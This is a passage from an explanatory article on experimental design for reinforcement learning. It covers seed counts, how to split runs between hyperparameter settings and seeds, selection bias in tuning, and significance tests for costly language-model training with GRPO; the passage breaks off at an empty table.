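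With 100 seeds and equal weight on every task, the intervals averaged 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. They became reliable only at roughly 50 to 100 seeds. When the weights came from the two-player game that Jordan and colleagues use to keep the choice of tasks from favouring any algorithm, the intervals were reliable from about ten seeds, but only because they were too wide to distinguish almost any of the algorithms. The paper concludes that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm and task.

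Three algorithms with well-separated scores were much easier to rank than three with similar scores, and using more tasks reduced the uncertainty. The number of seeds is hard to plan because nobody knows beforehand how close the best two algorithms' scores will be.

This experiment needs more runs than a comparison of two agents at fixed settings would, for two reasons. It uses the algorithm definitions from Jordan and colleagues, some of which draw hyperparameters at random for each run, so part of the spread comes from settings rather than seeds. It also corrects for multiple comparisons across all combinations of eight algorithms and 14 tasks, which raises the confidence level of each interval from 95% to about 99.96%. The bootstrap is least accurate at such extreme levels, which probably explains much of why its limit here is 50 to 100 seeds, while Agarwal and colleagues found ten sufficient.

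Because ranking algorithms takes so many runs, the paper suggests ranking them less often. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 131 compared algorithms on benchmarks and only 51 ran experiments to find out how an algorithm works. The effects in the second kind of experiment are often large enough to detect with far fewer runs on one small task.

### Matching the number to the question

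The recommendations range from ten seeds to more than 1,000, but they answer different questions. The figures below are for 80% power where the question concerns a difference:

| Question | Replicas per agent on each task |
|---|---|
| Does one agent beat another by 2σ or more on one task? | About 6, if scores are roughly bell-shaped |
| Does it win by σ on one task? | About 17 |
| Does it win by σ/2 on one task? | About 64 |
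| Does it win by σ/2 on average over 26 tasks? | 3 by the rule, about 10 for a trustworthy bootstrap interval |
| Which of several similar algorithms is best? | Hundreds to thousands |

Ten seeds per task is a sensible minimum for estimating an average over a benchmark or detecting large effects on a single task. It is too few to detect the differences of half a standard deviation or less that separate many published algorithms on any one task. Five seeds can support the claim that one agent works where another fails completely, but usually not that it is 10% better.

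Running more seeds does not correct a poorly chosen setting. On Point Push, lowering PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three of the safe algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a fourth algorithm, FOCOPS, that had beaten them at 0.3. More seeds at 0.3 would only have confirmed FOCOPS's lead.

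## Dividing runs between settings and seeds

A lab that wants its result to hold for more than one setting has to split its training runs between settings and seeds. With 60 runs per agent, it could train 60 settings once each, or 12 settings with five seeds each. The right split depends on whether the lab wants to know the agent's average score over all the settings or find the best setting.

### The variance of an average over settings

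Suppose a researcher draws $H$ settings at random and trains $S$ replicas at each. The score of replica $j$ at setting $i$ has three parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's average over the ranges, $a_i$ is how far setting $i$ lies above or below that average, and $e_{ij}$ is the random variation due to the seed. The standard deviation of $a_i$, $\sigma_h$, measures the spread between settings, and the standard deviation of $e_{ij}$, $\sigma_s$, measures the spread between seeds.

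All $S$ replicas at a setting share the same $a_i$, so averaging them reduces only the luck, whose variance falls to $\sigma_s^2/S$. The average score at one setting therefore has variance $\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_s^2/S$. The draws are independent, so averaging over $H$ settings divides this by $H$:

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{H} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{HS}$$

Since $HS$ is the total number of runs, the second term is the same however the lab splits its budget. The first term shrinks only when $H$ grows. For a fixed number of runs, the most precise average comes from one seed per setting, whatever the two spreads are. With $\sigma_h = 20$, $\sigma_s = 10$ and 60 runs, the splits compare as follows:

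| Settings | Seeds per setting | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 2 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 5 | 35 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 10 | 68 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 60 | 402 | 20.0 |

With five seeds per setting, the lab would need about 250 runs to match the precision of the first row. The last row shows the fixed-setting design used to estimate the average over the ranges. A lab that ran it would calculate a standard error of only 1.3, because scores from a single setting don't measure the spread between settings.

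*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible, for machine learning in general. In its experiments, random starting weights, the source that most evaluations vary, contributed only a small part of the variance. The split of the data into training and test sets contributed much more.

With one seed per setting, a researcher can't tell whether a bad score came from the setting or the seed. A few repeats solve this. Suppose the lab trains 45 settings and gives 15 of them a second seed. Half the average squared difference within the 15 pairs estimates $\sigma_s^2$, and the variance of the overall average rises only from 8.3 to 10.7.

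Kleuker and colleagues also count the randomness of testing, since a trained agent's score varies from one test episode to the next. If an agent succeeds in half its episodes, its success rate measured over 100 test episodes has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Test episodes usually take far less compute than training, so it's worth running enough of them to make this error small.

A lab with several tasks also has to decide whether to use the same settings on all of them. If it does ten runs on each of seven tasks, using the same ten settings every time, and a good setting on one task is equally good on the others, the variance of the overall average is $400/10 + 100/70$, or about 41. Using ten new settings for each task reduces it to $500/70$, or about 7. In practice, a setting's performance carries over only partly between tasks, so the gain is smaller. But measures of sensitivity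 and transfer need the same settings on every task, so a lab that wants them has to accept a less precise average.

### How many draws a comparison needs

Comparing two agents at one setting takes about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ replicas per agent. The same rule works with random settings if $\sigma$ includes all the variation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against using other kinds of spread, such as the fluctuations along a single learning curve.

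Suppose the lab wants to detect a difference of 10 points. At a fixed setting, only the seeds vary, so $\sigma^2 = 100$ and each agent needs 16 runs. If each agent gets its own random settings, $\sigma^2 = 400 + 100$, and each needs 79 runs.

Sharing the draws recovers much of this cost. Both agents train at the same $n$ settings, and the researcher averages the $n$ differences. A setting that is good for both agents raises both scores and drops out of the difference. If the setting effects of the two agents have a correlation $\rho$, one difference has variance

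$$2\sigma_h^2(1-\rho) + 2\sigma_s^2$$

and the number of shared settings is

$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{2\sigma_h^2(1-\rho) + 2\sigma_s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, the variance is $160 + 200 = 360$, and 29 runs per agent are enough. With $\rho = 0.5$, it takes 48. The same formula gives the smallest difference that a given number of draws can detect with 80% power:

| Settings per agent | Separate draws | Shared draws, $\rho = 0.8$ |
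|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 3.8 |

The fixed-setting design needs only 16 runs, but it compares the agents at just one setting. In this example, the true difference between the agents has a standard deviation of 12.6 across settings, so an agent that is 10 points better on average is worse at about 21% of them. If the standard setting is one of these, running more seeds there will make the wrong overall conclusion look more certain.

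These numbers depend on several assumptions. The first is that the setting effects of the two agents are positively correlated, which is plausible for two versions of the same algorithm. It fails for the invented agents C and D, whose best learning rates differ. Their scores across the five rates have a correlation of −0.12, so sharing draws would slightly increase the number of runs needed. Hyperparameters that only one agent has also lower the correlation. A pilot that uses single runs will understate $\rho$, because seed noise lowers the correlation between scores. In the example with $\rho = 0.8$, the correlation between single scores is 0.64.

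The rule also assumes that both agents vary equally between seeds. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and SAC at default settings with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks, and SAC varied less than PPO. When the spreads differ, $2\sigma_s^2$ becomes the sum of the two agents' variances between seeds. If one agent has a standard deviation of 10 between seeds and the other 20, a fixed-setting comparison needs 40 runs per agent, instead of the 16 needed when both have a standard deviation of 10.

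The third assumption is that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Tanaka and Mahmood found some distributions close to it, some skewed and some with two peaks. Only about 32% passed a standard test for a bell curve, but this overstates the problem, because with 100 runs the test can detect small departures that would hardly affect a comparison of averages. The cases with two peaks matter more. On a task where the agent must swing up a pendulum and balance it, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and the range within one standard deviation of the average did not include them. A small pilot on such a task may include no failures and give a $\sigma$ that is far too low.

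### Why picking the best setting needs repeats

Averaging over settings tends to cancel out lucky and unlucky seeds, but picking the highest score favors lucky ones. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, the standard deviation across seeds is 10 points, and each setting gets one run. The best of the 20 scores will on average be about 19 points above their shared true mean.

The error grows with the number of settings. With 100 equally good settings, the best score is about 25 points too high, and with 1,000 it is about 32. Patterson and colleagues, in their guide to designing experiments, point out that researchers can raise an algorithm's reported score by trying more settings, without changing the algorithm. Doing this to their own algorithm misleads readers, while doing it to a baseline makes the baseline look better than it is and may lead them to discard a useful idea.

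Averaging over seeds divides the error by the square root of the number of seeds. With the 20 equal settings, the error falls from 19 points with one seed per setting to 8 with five and 6 with ten. But repeats use up runs that could have tested more settings. The next table compares three ways to split 100 runs, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds. It shows the chosen setting's expected true score relative to the average setting, and how much the winning score overstates that true score.

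| Split of 100 runs | $\sigma_h = 20$: true score | Overstatement | $\sigma_h = 5$: true score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 settings, 1 seed | 44.9 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 22.4 |
| 20 settings, 5 seeds | 36.4 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 10 settings, 10 seeds | 30.4 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 2.6 |

When scores vary much more between settings than between seeds, running many settings once finds a better setting than repeating fewer of them, although the chosen setting's measured score is too high. Repeating fewer settings works better when they all perform similarly. The good settings in a search usually have closer scores than the whole set, so it makes sense to search widely with one seed and then repeat the most promising few.

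Repeats matter even more when each run either succeeds or fails. If a setting succeeds 70% of the time, a single run will usually make it look perfect. The chance that every run succeeds is 17% with five runs and 3% with ten. A lab that tries many such settings with five seeds each will almost certainly find at least one that wrongly appears reliable.

Rerunning the setting a search selects with new seeds, as in tune-and-report, gives an unbiased score for that setting. But Patterson and colleagues argue that this leaves the search runs out of the final estimate, and that the interval from the new runs doesn't account for the chance that the search picked the wrong setting. The result therefore tends to understate what the best setting could achieve, with an interval that is too narrow.

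They propose an alternative that takes less compute than repeating the whole search. The researcher resamples each setting's $N$ runs with replacement and averages them, then keeps the highest average across settings. Repeating this many times shows how much the choice of setting adds to the uncertainty. They suggest that ten runs per setting may be enough, instead of 30.

The method captures this uncertainty but does not remove the upward bias, because each repetition still picks the highest of several noisy averages. With 20 equally good settings and ten runs each, the highest plain average is about 6 points too high and the highest resampled average about 8 points too high. A researcher can avoid the bias by scoring the chosen setting only on the runs that the resample left out, about a third of them.

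A comparison also needs the same amount of searching for each agent, and Patterson and colleagues recommend at least testing the same number of settings. If one agent has a single hyperparameter and another has two, testing six values for the first agent means testing six combinations for the second, such as three values of one hyperparameter by two of the other. The second agent's search still covers fewer values of each hyperparameter, but testing equal numbers of settings stops one agent from winning merely because it had more chances to be lucky.

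### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured how far scores fall when the seeds change. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, where a two-jointed arm must swing itself up, and SAC on Pendulum. The tuning budget equaled ten full training runs. They judged each setting on 1, 3, 5 or 10 seeds, then tested the best setting on ten new seeds. The results for random search are below, and lower is better.

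| Tuning seeds | Acrobot, tuning | Acrobot, new seeds | Pendulum, tuning | Pendulum, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 89 | 168 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 151 | 159 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 135 | 398 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 145 | 150 |

With one tuning seed, the cost on new seeds was nearly double the tuning cost on both tasks. With ten seeds, the two costs were almost equal. The five-seed result on Pendulum doesn't fit this trend, probably because of one or two bad searches, as the standard deviation between tuning runs was 486.

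Two more elaborate methods did worse on Acrobot. DEHB tries many settings in short training runs and continues only the best. The settings it selected had a cost of 71 on the single tuning seed and 341 on new seeds. With five tuning seeds, the costs were 79 and 465. More tuning seeds should have narrowed this gap if lucky selection were the only cause, so something else probably contributed. PB2, which changes the hyperparameters during training, had costs above 350 on new seeds regardless of the number of tuning seeds.

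Eimer and colleagues conclude that tuning on more than three seeds tends to hurt, because evaluating each setting then takes more compute. The random search data do not support a limit of three, since ten seeds gave equally good results on both tasks and the standard deviations are too large to identify a best number of seeds. The evidence is much stronger for the main recommendation, which is that researchers should keep tuning and testing seeds apart, use the same test seeds for every agent, and give the baselines the same tuning budget as the new method. Scoring a new method on its tuning seeds and the baseline on new ones would give the new method a large advantage.

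In a second experiment, Eimer and colleagues repeated each search three times with five tuning seeds, then tested the selected settings on ten new seeds. The tasks were controlling three simulated robots and playing three Procgen games. With a budget equivalent to 16 or 64 full training runs, DEHB found settings that matched or beat the hand-tuned ones on average, while the designers of the Procgen baseline had used 810 runs. On the robot tasks, random search with the larger budget overfitted to the tuning seeds, as expected when a search compares more settings on the same few seeds.

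### Wrong rankings in 10,000 simulated papers

A lab can rank its agents in the wrong order because it chose the wrong settings for them. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They compared standard DQN, a variant with a different training loss, and two simpler algorithms on six small tasks. They tried 48 settings for each DQN version and 72 for each simpler algorithm, and ran every setting 250 times on each task.

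They treated the results of this large experiment as the truth. Then they simulated 10,000 papers, each of which had only a few runs per setting, tuned every algorithm separately on each task, and ranked the four. The table gives the share of papers with the wrong order:

| Task | 3 runs per setting | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
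| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

The simulated papers drew their runs from the same 250 that defined the right answer, so any error in those 250 does not count against them, and real papers would probably do somewhat worse. The number of runs needed also depends heavily on the task. In the table, ten runs were enough on Cartpole, but 30 were too few on Acrobot.

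The proposed remedy, which an earlier version of the paper, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, named in its title, is to choose one setting for all tasks. It has four steps:

1. Run every setting on every task with a few seeds, such as three.
2. Replace each score by the share of all runs on that task that scored lower, so that the tasks have a common scale.
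3. Pick the setting with the highest average over the tasks.
4. Rerun only that setting on every task, with many new seeds.

In a simulation with three tuning seeds and 250 runs in the final step, all 10,000 simulated papers ranked the four algorithms correctly overall. Three seeds were enough because settings were compared on their average over six tasks, which gave 18 runs per setting. The order on individual tasks was less reliable. The method took 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 for tuning each task separately with ten seeds. The search took about 660 of the 1,762 hours, and the final runs took the rest.

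The perfect record is partly due to the choice of algorithms, whose overall scores were well separated. Algorithms with closer scores would need more runs, and the final step would have to separate them.

Unlike tuning each task separately, the method also measures how well an agent does when one setting has to serve every task. Using one setting lowered some algorithms' scores, in some simulations by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The DQN variant looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with one shared setting it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

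Tuning on only two random tasks out of the six did not work as well. The order of the algorithms varied widely across the simulated papers, even with 100 runs per setting. The extra runs could not make up for the missing tasks, just as more seeds do not reduce the spread between settings in the variance formula.

The researchers then used the method to test a disputed claim about DDPG, which explores by adding noise to its actions. Some researchers thought that noise correlated over time worked better than independent noise. The experiment covered 36 settings on 28 simulated robot tasks, with three tuning runs and 30 final runs per task. Correlated noise did better on only 10 of the 28 tasks, and there was no meaningful difference on average.

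### Evidence from 160,000 trained policies

The largest body of data on how much settings and seeds vary in practice comes from *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. Its researchers trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU hours. Each algorithm usually got 200 trials per dataset, some from random search and some from a method that favours settings similar to those that did well earlier. All the training was offline, meaning that the agents learned only from recorded data.

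The researchers compared the variation between settings with the variation between five seeds at one good setting. The variation between settings was larger in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after they removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

The 92% probably overstates the case a little. Each trial had only one seed, so the spread between settings already includes seed luck. The researchers also divided each standard deviation by the average score, which makes the spread between settings look larger because the average over a whole search is lower than the average at a good setting. Similar spreads in the best quarter do not mean that settings stop mattering there. In the running example, settings vary twice as much as seeds, yet the scores of the top quarter would have a standard deviation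 of about 11, close to the seed deviation of 10.

*Beyond Success Rates*, another study of offline learning, also found little variation between seeds. The average variance at a fixed setting was between 0.001 and 0.006 for four algorithms on four tasks, which is a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points of success. For two of the algorithms, more successful settings often had higher seed variance, and for a third they had lower variance on two of the tasks. The formula for the average still holds when seed variance differs between settings, if $\sigma_s^2$ is the average variance over settings. However, a lab choosing the best setting needs to measure the spread between seeds at the settings it is considering.

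*JumpStart* recommends 25 to 50 tuning trials as a practical compromise, although the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to settle than the best scores did. In the running example, 25 shared settings would detect a difference of 10.6 points and 50 would detect 7.5, which is too coarse to separate algorithms with similar scores.

The researchers also compared their tuned versions of five algorithms with the original code, run with published or recommended hyperparameters. The tuned versions scored much higher, and the ranking changed. On 49 shared datasets, IQL overtook BCQ, which also learns from recorded data with value estimates. Plain imitation of the recorded actions, which often came near the bottom in earlier comparisons, moved to about the middle. Part of the gain in scores comes from selection, because the researchers chose the best of 200 trials on the same datasets where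 they reported the results. Selection less easily explains the change in ranking, since every algorithm had a similar search.

Averaging the top quarter of settings, as the researchers did, limits the selection bias but does not remove it. If all settings were equally good, the top quarter would still average 1.27 standard deviations of the seed noise too high. The 95th-percentile settings, when retrained, scored nearly the same as the top-quarter average, but this may be because two errors offset each other. Lucky runs raise the top-quarter average, while weaker settings lower it relative to a score at the 95th percentile. In the running example, the top-quarter average would be 28 points above average and the retrained 95th-percentile score would be 29 points above.

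To check whether their search ranges were too narrow, the researchers counted how many trials had at least one hyperparameter within 5% of a boundary, both among all trials and among the best tenth. They needed the figure for all trials as a baseline because the share rises with the number of hyperparameters. With ten hyperparameters, about 65% of random settings have at least one value that close to a boundary.

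| Algorithm | Best tenth of trials | All trials | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 32.8% | 35.3% | −2.5 |
| Imitation | 33.5% | 33.9% | −0.4 |
| IQL | 71.2% | 71.1% | +0.1 |
| ReBRAC | 74.6% | 71.6% | +3.1 |
| CQL | 83.3% | 78.5% | +4.8 |

The median difference over nine algorithms was 0.1 points, so the ranges were generally wide enough. CQL may be an exception, since its best tenth contained at least a thousand trials and chance would rarely produce a 4.8-point gap in a group that large. The check also pools all the hyperparameters, so it could miss a cluster at one end of a single range. Counting each hyperparameter separately would reveal it.

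**Better defaults.** Finally, the researchers used the searches to build new standard settings. They took the best 10% of trials on each training task and pooled them. The new default for each numerical hyperparameter was the median of these values, and for each categorical one it was the most common choice. They tested the new defaults on 25 tasks that had played no part in building them, using six algorithms:

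| Setting | Interquartile mean score |
|---|---|
| Defaults of the d3rlpy library | 0.47 |
| New defaults from other tasks | 0.70 |
| Tuned on the task itself | 0.93 |

The new defaults recovered half of the gain from tuning without any trials on the new task. For each hyperparameter, the researchers marked the region that contained 80% of the good values on a task. Depending on the algorithm, the new defaults fell inside this region 61% to 83% of the time, random draws 52% to 63%, and library defaults 33% to 63%. For at least one algorithm, library defaults were therefore less likely than random values to fall inside the region. Comparing algorithms at fixed library defaults could easily penalise one of them for its library's choices.

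These offline results may not carry over to agents that collect their own data. One bad update cannot spoil an offline agent's training data, and several of the algorithms in *JumpStart* are close to supervised learning. In a small comparison by Tanaka and Mahmood, the middle 90% of supervised runs spanned at most 5% of the possible range of scores, while PPO and DQN varied far more on the plotted tasks. Seeds may therefore matter more in online learning, and a search of 25 to 50 single runs may be less reliable there.

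Online experiments do show large differences between settings. Eimer and colleagues varied one hyperparameter at a time for PPO, DQN and SAC, with five seeds per value. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. This compares only the best and worst values in each range, so it is less informative about typical settings.

If results do vary more across seeds online, sampling settings adds relatively few runs. With a standard deviation across seeds of 20 instead of 10, detecting a 10-point difference takes 63 runs per agent at a fixed setting and 76 with random settings that both agents share.

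## When each training run is expensive

Sixty or seventy runs per agent are practical when a run takes minutes on one processor, but not for most labs that apply reinforcement learning to language models. These labs start with a model that can already write and train it further with rewards for correct answers. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and the update makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the models in *QLPO* this way on 32 graphics processors.

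A lab whose training runs are expensive can run many settings once each and analyse the results together, run a few seeds at one setting, or experiment on something cheaper.

### One sweep for ten hyperparameters

Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, trained a model to do tasks on websites, such as filling in a form or ordering a laptop. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a student model with 8 billion parameters learned to imitate a large teacher model's successful attempts. The researchers branched off from several points in this stage and continued training with GRPO. They kept 23 tasks from one benchmark and 7 from another out of training.

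The GRPO stage had ten hyperparameters, and repeating every experiment with several seeds was too expensive. They trained 1,370 runs instead, each at a different setting drawn from lists of values, and resampled the results:

1. Draw a new set of runs from the sweep with replacement, giving runs with rarer values a higher chance so that each value gets an equal share.
2. Find the best run in the new set and credit a win to the value it used.
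3. Record the best score among the runs with each value.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The share of wins estimates how likely a value is to belong to the best setting, and the recorded scores give a 95% interval for what each value can reach.

The comparison used the best score for each batch size because a new batch size usually needs a new learning rate, and averaging over unsuitable learning rates would make a good batch size look bad.

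A decoding temperature of 0.25, which makes the model's word choices fairly predictable, worked best from all three starting points they analysed. The best values for other settings depended on how much imitation training the model had already had. Discount factors above 0.9 suited models with little or no imitation training, while about 0.5 suited heavily trained ones. A curriculum that favoured half-mastered tasks helped the model with no imitation training and hurt the others. They needed one setting for the main comparison, so they pooled the runs from all starting points and used the values that did best in the resampling.

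They then repeated the analysis with scores from the tasks held out of training. The preferred values were similar, though the curriculum and the use of error messages sometimes helped more on these tasks.

### What reusing a sweep can show

As in the large PPO study, each run in the sweep counts towards the analysis of every hyperparameter. Each starting point has its own runs, so agreement between them is also informative. If temperature had no effect, there would be only a 4% chance of the same one of its five values performing best at all three starting points. The chance would be 25% for a yes/no choice with no effect.

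Win rates can look like strong evidence for one option of a yes/no choice even when the choice has no effect. The best run in the sweep used one of the two options, and a resample as large as the sweep includes that run 63% of the time. That option wins all of those resamples and, on average, half of the other 37%, for a total of about 82%. The PPO study instead counted how often each option appeared among the top 5% of runs, which depends less on any single run.

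Vattikonda and colleagues are too generous in calling their estimate of each value's best score unbiased. Each setting ran once, so the highest score probably includes some luck, and no resample can contain a score higher than the best one observed. Resampling also cannot test settings that nobody ran, and the sweep covered fewer than 2% of the 80,640 combinations of listed values. The researchers acknowledge that a fuller search could change their conclusions.

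The check on new tasks guards against settings that suit only the training tasks, but not against lucky seeds, because it rescores the same runs. A model that got a lucky seed is likely to do well on both sets of tasks. Testing whether a result was due to luck requires new runs at the chosen setting.

The headline results also depend on selecting the best runs. Imitation followed by GRPO succeeded on 67.2% of new variants of the training tasks in the easier benchmark, compared with 55.2% for imitation alone and 43.5% for GRPO alone. The researchers had branched from an imitation run in the top tenth, so they averaged the best two of ten GRPO runs to make the comparison fairer. The best two of ten are about 1.3 standard deviations above a typical run, so someone who trains once should expect lower success rates.

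### Three seeds at one setting

Many language-model papers from 2026 use a small version of the fixed-setting design, with three seeds at one setting. Three of them compare a modified GRPO with the plain version:

- QLPO, from Chen and colleagues, trains on a selected half of the model's answers to make its reasoning shorter.
- VEPO, from Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, adds a bonus for variety among correct answers.
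- Cue-GRPO, from *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), gives more credit to rare correct solutions.

The table shows means and standard deviations over three seeds, for models with 7 billion parameters:

| Comparison | Plain GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| QLPO, accuracy (%) | 68.7 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.4 |
| QLPO, answer length (tokens) | 9,256 ± 1,076 | 6,753 ± 830 |
| VEPO, accuracy (%) | 58.9 ± 0.4 | 61.1 ± 0.4 |
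| Cue-GRPO, problems solved in one attempt (%) | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 8.4 ± 0.2 |
| Cue-GRPO, problems solved within 256 attempts (%) | 45.2 ± 2.3 | 48.5 ± 3.2 |

QLPO's accuracy gain of 0.3 points is within seed noise. Confirming a real difference of that size would take about 36 runs per method. But Chen and colleagues mainly want to show that shorter answers do not reduce accuracy, and three seeds are fairly informative about that. The 95% interval for the accuracy difference runs from about −0.7 to +1.3 points, so a large loss is unlikely. The 27% cut in length is about three times its standard error.

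On single attempts, Cue-GRPO trails plain GRPO by 0.1 and 0.5 points on two seeds and leads by 1.0 on the third, seed 42. The paper's main experiment used seed 42, so its main results show a single-attempt gain that is absent on the other two seeds. At 256 attempts, Cue-GRPO leads on all three seeds, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points.

Sharing seeds between methods seems to help more here than it did in the traffic-light experiments. VEPO's gains on the three shared seeds were 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 0.26. With separate seeds, the standard deviation would have been about 0.59. For Cue-GRPO, sharing seeds cut the standard deviation from about 4 points to 1 at 256 attempts, but did not help for single attempts.

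A plausible reason is that both methods start from the same trained model, so a shared seed can give them the same training examples. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to find items on a screen, the seed controls which 8,000 training prompts the model sees, their order, and the random choices in its answers. Every run started from the same weights. Three seeds of the best configuration differed by at most 0.9 points on any of three tests.

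These small spreads apply to only one setting. Fu and colleagues chose the strength of VEPO's bonus by a grid search over five values. Plain GRPO has no bonus to tune, so part of VEPO's lead may come from the extra tuning.

### Test questions and training runs

A benchmark score can vary with both the choice of test questions and the training run. Papers often report only the variation from the choice of questions, because testing a finished model on many questions takes far less compute than training another model.

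*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) adds noise inside a model that reasons about images, so that the model's attempts differ more. A test of the improvement pooled 21,342 question records from two seeds and gave a p-value of 0.00027. The researchers note that they trained each configuration once, except for three that had a second seed. Their tests therefore compare specific trained models. Such a small p-value shows that one model beats another, but rerunning the same method could still produce a worse model.

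If *n* runs take the same test of *Q* questions, the squared standard error of the average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Q}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation between training runs and *p* is the share of correct answers. With 1,000 questions and 75% correct, the second part alone gives an error of 1.4 points. If training runs vary by 4.4 points, the total error for one run is 4.6. Ten times as many questions would reduce it only to 4.4, while four runs on the original questions would reduce it to 2.6.

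If training runs vary by only 0.5 points, as in several of the GRPO examples, the choice of test questions adds more error than the variation between runs, and a longer test is a better use of the budget than more runs. Comparing two models on the same questions also cancels part of the error from the questions.

### Eleven seeds, or forty

The 4.4-point figure comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, who trained models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they tried to improve accuracy with better data. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting.

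From the standard deviation of 4.4, they calculated that 90% power would require about 11 seeds per version to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect. At 80% power, the numbers fall to about 8 and 30.

Those numbers come from three seeds of supervised fine-tuning, not from the study's reinforcement learning stage. The seed set the starting weights of a small trainable add-on to the model and the order of the data. The GRPO runs above varied much less, but their scores were averaged over several benchmarks, and each spread is based on only three seeds.

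Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation. By their formula, detecting the 6.3-point effect could therefore take from 3 to about 400 seeds. The scores may not follow a bell curve, since two runs agreed closely and one collapsed. One collapse in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

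Training 11 seeds per version was too expensive, but one accuracy effect still appeared in a pool of 15 models that had already been trained. The six trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6%, and the nine also trained on ordinary examples averaged 66.7%. A permutation test gave p = 0.0008. However, the two groups had different mixes of training-data versions, and a test that compared models only within the same version gave p = 0.125. That test had so few possible arrangements that its p-value could not have gone below 0.06.

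Some outcomes were clear without such pooling. Before fine-tuning, the model reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 Greek questions. After fine-tuning, the models from all three seeds almost always did. With only a few runs, a lab learns most by measuring effects this large relative to the noise.

### Why three against three cannot go below 1 in 20

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would separate two groups at least as clearly as the experiment did. Suppose three runs of a new method all beat three runs of the baseline. If the method made no difference, any three of the six scores would be equally likely to be its scores. There are 20 ways to choose three scores from six, and only one gives the new method the top three. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20, which is the smallest possible with three runs per method, however large the gap.

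| Runs per group | Ways to divide the scores | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 5 and 3 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

With three runs in each group, the smallest possible one-sided p-value from a permutation test is 0.05, and the smallest two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.10. If the groups share three seeds, the corresponding paired test randomly flips the sign of the difference for each seed. There are only eight ways to assign the signs, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 0.125. Getting below 0.05 takes at least five pairs.

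A t-test can give much smaller p-values from the same data, such as about 0.002 for VEPO's gains of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on a smaller model. The p-value is smaller because the t-test assumes that the gains follow a bell curve, and three numbers are too few to check that. Fu and colleagues say that their three seeds support repeatability but not strong claims of significance, which is fair.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, ran eight of these tests on simulated driving agents, with three or five runs per group. Six tests reached the smallest possible p-value when each run's score was the average of its last ten training rounds, but only three did when the score came from the final round alone. Even a result that reaches this minimum can be fragile. In other driving tasks, two sets of agents trained with the same configuration differed by 7 to 8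 points in their rates of very high-cost episodes, compared with a main reported improvement of 12 points.

### Smaller models and shorter runs

A lab can also tune hyperparameters on a smaller model and then train the large model once. This works only if the settings that perform best at small scale also do so at large scale, and recent evidence on this is mixed.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) tested nine settings on models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, so it is a relative of GRPO and not the same method. The researchers compared the order of the settings with a rank correlation, where −1 means the reverse order:

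| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
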